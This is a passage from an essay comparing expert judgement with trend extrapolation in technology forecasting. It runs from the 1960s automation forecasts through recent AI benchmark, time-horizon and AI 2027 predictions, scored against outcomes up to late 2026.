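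The commission's forecasts were the most accurate. It correctly predicted that automation would not cause mass unemployment, and most of the projections it published for 1975 were within a few per cent of the actual figures. The memorandum's forecast of unemployment was wrong, and so was the input-output model's forecast for clerical work as a whole.

Method explains part of this. The commission checked the argument for mass unemployment against measured output per hour, whereas the memorandum's signers argued from what machines might be able to do. But Leontief and Duchin also made calculations, using a more elaborate model, and the errors in their largely guessed inputs carried through to their results.

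The commission also had an easier task, because it looked only ten years ahead and unemployment was already falling while its members wrote. Kahn and Wiener's forecasts of working hours allow a fairer comparison, because they predicted the same quantity for the same year both by extending the trend and by judging how it would change. Extending the trend gave the more accurate forecast.

Later official projections also suggest that a measured trend is hard to beat. *The quality of BLS projections* (Rosenthal, 1999) found that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) had projected broad occupational trends fairly accurately but had not improved over time. Its projections for 1995 allowed for office computers and correctly showed many clerical occupations growing slowly or shrinking, according to *Evaluating the 1995 occupational employment projections* (Veneri, 1997). The error for clerical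 workers as a group was 8.3 per cent, smaller than the input-output model's. But *Evaluating BLS labor force, employment, and occupation projections for 2000* (Stekler and Thomas, 2005) found that most of the projections for 2000 were only about as accurate as naive extrapolation.

### The paperless office and the household robot

In June 1975 BusinessWeek published an article on the office of the future. George Pake, who ran Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, correctly expected that by 1995 he would have a screen and keyboard on his desk and use them to call up documents. Vincent Giuliano, a consultant at Arthur D. Little, predicted that businesses would be using less paper for records and letters by 1980 and that most record-handling would be electronic by 1990.

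The prediction about paper was roughly twenty years too early. World consumption of office paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2000, because computers came with cheap printers and made documents easier to produce and revise. American use peaked around 2000 and has since fallen by about half. People began printing less only once screens were good enough to read from and portable enough to carry to a meeting.

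Household robots failed at an earlier stage. In 1982 the American firm Heath began selling HERO 1, a small mobile robot that cost about $1,500 as a kit. It could speak, sense its surroundings and lift light objects, but not do useful housework. Keen hobbyists could afford it, so the main obstacle was its limited abilities.

In a Toronto Star article about life in 2019, published at the end of 1983, Asimov predicted that robots would "penetrate the home" within a generation. iRobot launched its Roomba vacuum cleaner in 2002 and had sold more than 25 million home robots by 2019, so he was right if machines that do one job count. But these robots have not noticeably reduced housework. Americans spent about 1.8 hours a day on household activities in both 2003 and 2019, since vacuuming is a small part of that work, which also includes cooking, other cleaning, laundry and repairs.

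### More code, but little more software in use

AI coding tools are a recent example of the gap between what a machine can do and what changes as a result. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared people who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types, to agents that carry out tasks on their own.

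For developers who adopted all the tools, the estimated increases were:

| Stage | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code written | About 17-fold |
| Sets of changes saved ("commits") | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Versions released to users | 30% |

People still have to review code, combine it with other work and decide when to release it. Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI output and human effort are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If the two contributed equally to a finished product and human effort stayed fixed, doubling the AI's output would raise total output by about 21 per cent, and unlimited AI output would raise it by only 26 per cent.

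The effect on users was smaller still. The number of new applications rose in most of the four online marketplaces studied, but total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The new applications may have been poor, or people may have needed longer to find them, but the data don't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where the benefits could be larger.

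The developers chose whether to adopt the tools, so some of the measured increase may reflect who adopted them and when. The researchers tried to limit this effect by matching developers on their earlier activity. The gap between writing and releasing software is harder to explain by self-selection, because it appears among the same developers. Given this gap, a forecaster who extended the growth in code would overestimate how much software is released today. The gap may narrow as agents take over reviewing and testing, so assuming that it is permanent could lead to underestimates of later releases.

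## AI forecasts since 2016: judgement and trends compared

Among the older forecasts, extending a measured trend usually worked better than judgement, though the evidence came from only a few documents. AI forecasts made since 2016 provide a second test, and they are easier to score than RAND's. RAND's panellists gave dates, often decades ahead, by which they thought loosely worded events had an even chance of happening. Recent forecasters typically give a probability or a range for a test score one to three years ahead, and the organisers publish in advance how each question will be settled. Graders can therefore measure the size of an error and check whether forecasters were overconfident. But these questions are also easier to answer, because most concern quantities that are already being measured.

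### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest sets of judgement-based forecasts come from surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the answers 352 researchers gave in 2016. The survey team saw reason to expect some skill, because progress in many technologies had been regular over long periods and averaging many predictions usually improves them. They also noted that many of the milestones were predicted to occur within ten years, so the forecasts could be checked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers 2,778 researchers who answered in 2023. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that a third survey, in December 2024, had more than 1,000 respondents.

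The table covers the milestones due by 2028 from the two papers' abstracts, and one milestone from the third survey. "On time" again means within Mullins's 30 per cent margin.

| Survey | Milestone | Median date | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Translate as well as an amateur fluent in both languages | 2024 | Language models could by about 2023 | On time |
| 2016 | Write a high-school essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | Language models could by 2023 | Just on time |
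| 2016 | Drive a truck better than the average driver | 2027 | Driverless trucks began carrying freight in Texas in 2025, on few routes | Still open |
| 2023 | Build a payment website from scratch | 2028 or earlier | Coding agents could by about 2025 | Correct |
| 2023 | Write a song that passes for a popular musician's | 2028 or earlier | Song generators could by about 2025, on a loose reading | Correct |
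| 2023 | Download a language model and train it further, unaided | 2028 or earlier | Coding agents could by about 2025 | Correct |
| 2024 | Solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 | OpenAI's AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis in November | 28 years early |

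The researchers did well on language and software but very badly on mathematics. The 2016 survey also did badly on mathematics, with a median date of about 2050 for AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students. In 2025 a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's paper, on which the best student had scored 90. But the researchers surveyed in 2016 also expected a robot to fold laundry as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, and none could.

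In a 2016 survey, AI researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2061. Researchers surveyed in 2022 put the date at 2060, and those surveyed in 2023 put it at 2047. A 13-year change between surveys one year apart suggests that researchers did not hold the earlier estimates firmly. Most of the milestones in these surveys have no series of past values to extend, so we can't compare the researchers' forecasts with a trend line.

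### Superforecasters and domain experts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on risks to humanity with 169 participants. Some were experts in the relevant subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had been settled. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

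| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat these as four yes-or-no forecasts, the Brier score is 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts, compared with 0.25 for giving every event a 50% chance. These scores exaggerate the failure because all four events happened. A group that gives low probabilities gets no credit here for doubting breakthroughs that others expected but that never came.

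The forecasters overestimated progress in some technologies outside AI. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually captured. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, so the superforecasters' weakness was specific to AI.

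The Institute also compared the participants with two naive baselines, "no change" and a continuation of the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, with weak evidence that it beat "no change" but none that it beat the trend. The baselines did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, so this result may not apply to AI, which changed quickly.

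Professional forecasters had already underestimated AI progress in a contest that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt arranged in 2021. Asked to predict test scores a year ahead, they expected the best model to score 12.7 per cent on MATH, but it scored 50.3 per cent. When he repeated the contest, forecasters again underestimated progress, and experts did so even more, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) instead reports that superforecasters underestimated progress most, and that machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year. The two accounts may describe different rounds.

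### A good year and a bad one

From November 2024 to January 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, surveyed 421 people about how far AI would progress by the end of 2025 (*How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*). Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results. The starting values in the table include results from OpenAI's o3 model, which the company announced while the survey was open. A minus sign means the forecast was too low.

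| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 points |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20 points |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 points |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 points |
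| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | −$14.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | +1.4 points |

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast was off by 10 points on average, against 30 for a forecast of "no change". Respondents could also give a range that they thought 80 per cent likely to contain the answer. On the five benchmarks, these ranges contained it 81 per cent of the time on average. They were far better calibrated than Kahn and Wiener's forecasts, though the ranges for revenue contained the answer only 58 per cent of the time.

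The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck, because errors in opposite directions offset each other. The median was about 30 per cent too low among people who answered before the o3 announcement and about 10 per cent too high among those who answered afterwards. Precise rules also did not prevent every dispute over scoring. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July, and OpenAI abolished one of the four risk categories that the survey asked about. OpenAI's risk ratings rose in the other three. The median respondent had given those increases probabilities of 60, 65 and 30 per cent, which yield a Brier score of 0.26, no better than giving each a 50 per cent chance.

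Todd, who writes about AI and its risks, reviewed 18 months of forecasts in October 2026 and found much larger errors. On a Forecasting Research Institute panel in August 2025, he had predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32 per cent by the end of 2026. It reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. He also predicted a best score of 23 per cent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but the best model had reached 53 per cent by the end of 2025.

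Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel on both tests, yet his FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2026 was lower than the AI Digest respondents' forecast for the end of 2025. The results therefore depend heavily on who answers. AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and social media, and half of its respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

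Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, followed by AI experts. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and he suggests reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months. This finding about leaders is less certain because it depends on which of their many statements he counts. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, where most correctly expected no large effect on employment or output by now.

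He gives two reasons for his own errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and since he did not know whether this would last, he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also read test scores on the wrong scale. A rise from 2 to 4 per cent can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20. One way to allow for this is to convert scores to log-odds:

log-odds = ln(score ÷ (100 − score))

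The best FrontierMath score rose from 2.0 per cent at the end of November 2024 to 40.7 per cent at the end of 2025, an increase of 3.5 in log-odds over 13 months. At that pace, it would have reached about 89 per cent by the end of September 2026, when the actual figure was 94. A straight line through the raw scores gives only 67 per cent. But most of the increase in log-odds came in December 2024, when o3 raised the score to about 24 per cent, and a log-odds line starting from that score gives only 55 per cent for September 2026. All these lines also use a score from late 2025 that Todd did not have in August 2025, and someone who already knows the result can pick the scale and starting point that fit it.

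### METR's time horizons

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. In March 2025 METR estimated that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It added that the doubling time might have fallen to between three and five months in 2024, but this was based on six data points, according to *METR Time Horizons*.

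The best model then was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with a horizon of about one hour. The table extends both trends from that point, using a doubling time of four months for the faster one.

| Model | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 4.8 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3.1 hours | 7.3 hours | About 12 hours |

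The estimate for Opus 4.5 comes from *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, 2026), an interview with a METR researcher. The estimate for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

The long-run trend was too low by a factor of two after nine months and almost four after a year. It would not have reached 12 hours until March 2027, more than a year late, which is outside a 30 per cent margin. The faster trend was almost exactly right for Opus 4.5 and too low for Opus 4.6.

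A forecaster in March 2025 therefore had two trends to choose from, and the data did not show which was better. The longer trend used more data, which usually improved forecasts in Farmer and Lafond's tests, but its forecast was worse here. Later estimates of the doubling time also varied. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, while *METR Time Horizons* gives about three and a half months for recent models.

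The outcomes have also become less certain. METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because its test has few very long tasks and it had to guess how long people would need for some of them. That range includes the faster trend's forecast of 7.3 hours but excludes the slower trend's 3.1. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such capabilities were getting harder to measure.

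### When a trend changes slope

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. The index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when companies introduced models that reason at length before answering. Extending the earlier trend would have predicted only about half the progress that followed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a similar change in other measures, but not in one based on a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

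An even sharper change appeared in 2026. A language model's pretraining teaches it to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it does so. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the loss of OpenAI's models since 2022 on the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to these data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Extending the old line from February to November 2026 gives a fall of less than 0.02, compared with about 0.12 on the new line.

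This is a strong case against simple extrapolation, since nothing in more than three years of steady data pointed to the change. But people who knew the company might have expected some of it. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to make its pretraining runs larger, and that a model in about March 2026 combined two years of research at once. If so, the steep line reflects OpenAI catching up and would be a poor guide to 2027. The explanation relies on outside estimates and a remark by an OpenAI executive, and gw presents it as the hypothesis to beat but doesn't claim to have proved it.

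Loss is also an incomplete measure of what a model can do. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a stage after pretraining that rewards successful answers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that loss can be used to forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on reinforcement learning.

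In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's loss departed from its trend but two indices of capability did not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use long answers. A forecaster who inferred capability directly from loss would have missed the speed-up of 2024 and expected too much from the recent fall in loss.

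METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models are also improving faster, at about twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the uncertainty range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's help with research probably caused most of the speed-up, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

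The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), offers another explanation, that Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. Each company's rate of progress roughly doubled once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. If this explanation is right, forecasters should expect the new rate to continue, whereas the rate may keep rising if the cause is AI's own contribution. The two explanations imply very different forecasts for 2027, and the published data do not yet show which is right.

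Extrapolating trends has sometimes overestimated growth. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power used in the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year. But in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) guessed that by February 2026 no leading company had done a substantially larger run than the one for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier. They stress that the guess could be wrong because companies disclose little. If it is right, the trend in computing power gave a figure four to five times too high in the same year that the main trend in time horizons gave one that was too low.

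### From test scores to ordinary work

A correct forecast of a test score may still mislead someone who wants to know what AI can do at work. METR reports in its *Notes* that maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic checks in SWE-bench Verified. For this reason, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI.

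Naam estimates that in September 2026 the best models had a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 per cent reliability on METR's kind of task. He estimates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure for real work and 177 times Google's, which implies about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolated trends.

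The size of the gap depends on his figure of 26.7 hours, which he calculated from Epoch's capabilities index, not from METR's tests. Todd reports that the 80 per cent horizon passed three hours in April, and in October he thought six hours was about right for the end of the year. With six hours in place of 26.7, the ratio to OpenAI's figure would be 30. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks were impossible, which would lower AI's success rate without showing that AI was weak. Even a 30-fold gap is large, and it resembles the gap between writing code and releasing software. Trends in time horizons have predicted performance on tasks that a computer can check, but they are a poor guide to how much ordinary work AI can do alone.

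### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, is a scenario in the style of Kahn's but with many more numbers. It describes month by month how AI might automate its own research and surpass people during 2027. The group chose the dates using models of computing power, time horizons and research speed, and connected them with a narrative.

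Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of the scenario's authors, graded its predictions for 2025 by a pace of progress:

pace = actual progress ÷ predicted progress over the same period

They put overall progress at about 65 per cent of the forecast pace, and raised this to about 75 per cent in July 2026 after more data came in. At 65 per cent, a development predicted for 12 months ahead takes about 18.5 months, which is 54 per cent longer than forecast and a miss under the 30 per cent rule. At 75 per cent it takes 33 per cent longer, which is still narrowly a miss.

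| Prediction | Predicted | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Too high by 10.5 points |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Too low by $2 billion |
| OpenAI valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | Four months early |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion | Too low by $27 billion |

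The last row comes from Todd, and the others from Lifland and Kokotajlo. Progress on the time horizon was at 104 per cent of the pace in their central model, but at 66 per cent of the pace shown on the graph they originally published, which contained an error.

The overall figure also depends on how the graders combined the predictions. Averaging over categories gave between 58 and 66 per cent, averaging over individual predictions gave 75 per cent, and the median prediction was at 84 per cent. Their grading is more credible than Kurzweil's grading of his own predictions because they preferred the lower figures, which are less flattering to them, and published a spreadsheet of their verdicts.

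*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* judges that most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on pace. For example, the scenario predicted that agents able to order food or manage a spreadsheet would appear in mid-2025 and struggle to win many users, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent fitted this. But such predictions have no chance baseline or difficulty rating, and some companies were already selling early versions of these agents. One reader of the LessWrong copy objected that nobody can yet grade the scenario's claims about whether the models are aligned, meaning whether their goals match what their developers intend.

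AI 2027 is still one of the more accurate forecasts of the period. Todd agrees, citing progress at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace, and Mowshowitz thinks METR's findings at Anthropic mean AI research is several months ahead of it. Naam disagrees, because the scenario's time horizons were more than 100 times as long as those he found in real work. The boldest predictions are for 2027 and are not yet due. Most of those already graded concern quantities with a clear trend, so their accuracy is weak evidence that the rest of the scenario will happen as described.

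### Judges and trend lines on the same question

A fair comparison of judgement and trend extrapolation requires forecasts from both methods on the same question, made at about the same time. Few published forecasts allow this.

| Question | Judges | Trend line | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion | At most $19 billion | $30.4 billion |
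| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | About 3 hours | 2.2 or 7.7 hours | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| 50% time horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | Just under 20 hours | About 12 hours by February |
| AI matches superforecasters | 2028, 2030 or 2033 | 2026 or 2027 | Probably July 2026 |

Epoch AI calculated that a forecaster who knew the companies' true revenue at the end of 2024 and tripled it would have predicted $19.2 billion. That was slightly better than the judges' forecast of $16 billion but still far too low, because revenue grew almost fivefold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who came third among the 421 respondents, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she had been much too cautious about revenue and slightly too optimistic about benchmarks.

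OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had an 80 per cent time horizon of about 25 minutes. Doubling that every seven months gives 2.2 hours by the end of 2026, and doubling it every four months gives 7.7 hours. Most of the panel that Todd joined expected about 3 hours, while Todd chose 6. The panel's forecasts were more accurate than the slower trend, but the faster trend will probably prove more accurate than most of them.

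In January 2026, Cotra forecast the 50 per cent horizon for the end of the year. She started from the long-run trend, which implied a little under 20 hours, and raised this to 24 because progress might have sped up, with a middle 60 per cent range of 15 to 40 hours. By early March she considered her forecast much too conservative. She was right to adjust upwards, but METR's wide margins of error make it hard to say how far the adjustment fell short.

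**AI as a forecaster.** ForecastBench compares AI's forecasts of events with those of superforecasters. The superforecasters were clearly ahead when Karger, Bastani and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *ForecastBench* (2024). The Institute's panel later predicted when AI would overtake superforecasters. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Alexander recalls in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) that people who extended the trend in scores had long expected 2026 or 2027.

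In July 2026 the Institute announced that AI had probably matched skilled people at forecasting, meaning that their scores were statistically indistinguishable (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. It objects to the benchmark's design and has not found AI to be as good as superforecasters in its own work, though it admits that its sample is small.

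A separate contest supports the Institute. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professional forecasters led the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). A year earlier the gap had been about 20 points. The AI systems had drawn level with the professionals but not overtaken them, so the superforecasters' forecast of 2028 could still turn out to be close. The experts and the public almost certainly predicted too late a date, and the trend line was at least nearly right.

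**Spending on training.** Forecasts from judgement and from trends differed most on how fast companies would increase spending on their largest training runs. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts with Epoch AI's. Superforecasters expected growth of 6 to 11 per cent a year, other experts 6 to 20 per cent, and Epoch 34 to 91 per cent. Over ten years, spending would grow less than 3-fold at 11 per cent a year, 19-fold at 34 per cent and about 650-fold at 91 per cent. These forecasts can't be scored yet, because companies seldom publish the cost of a single run and much of the forecast period lies ahead.
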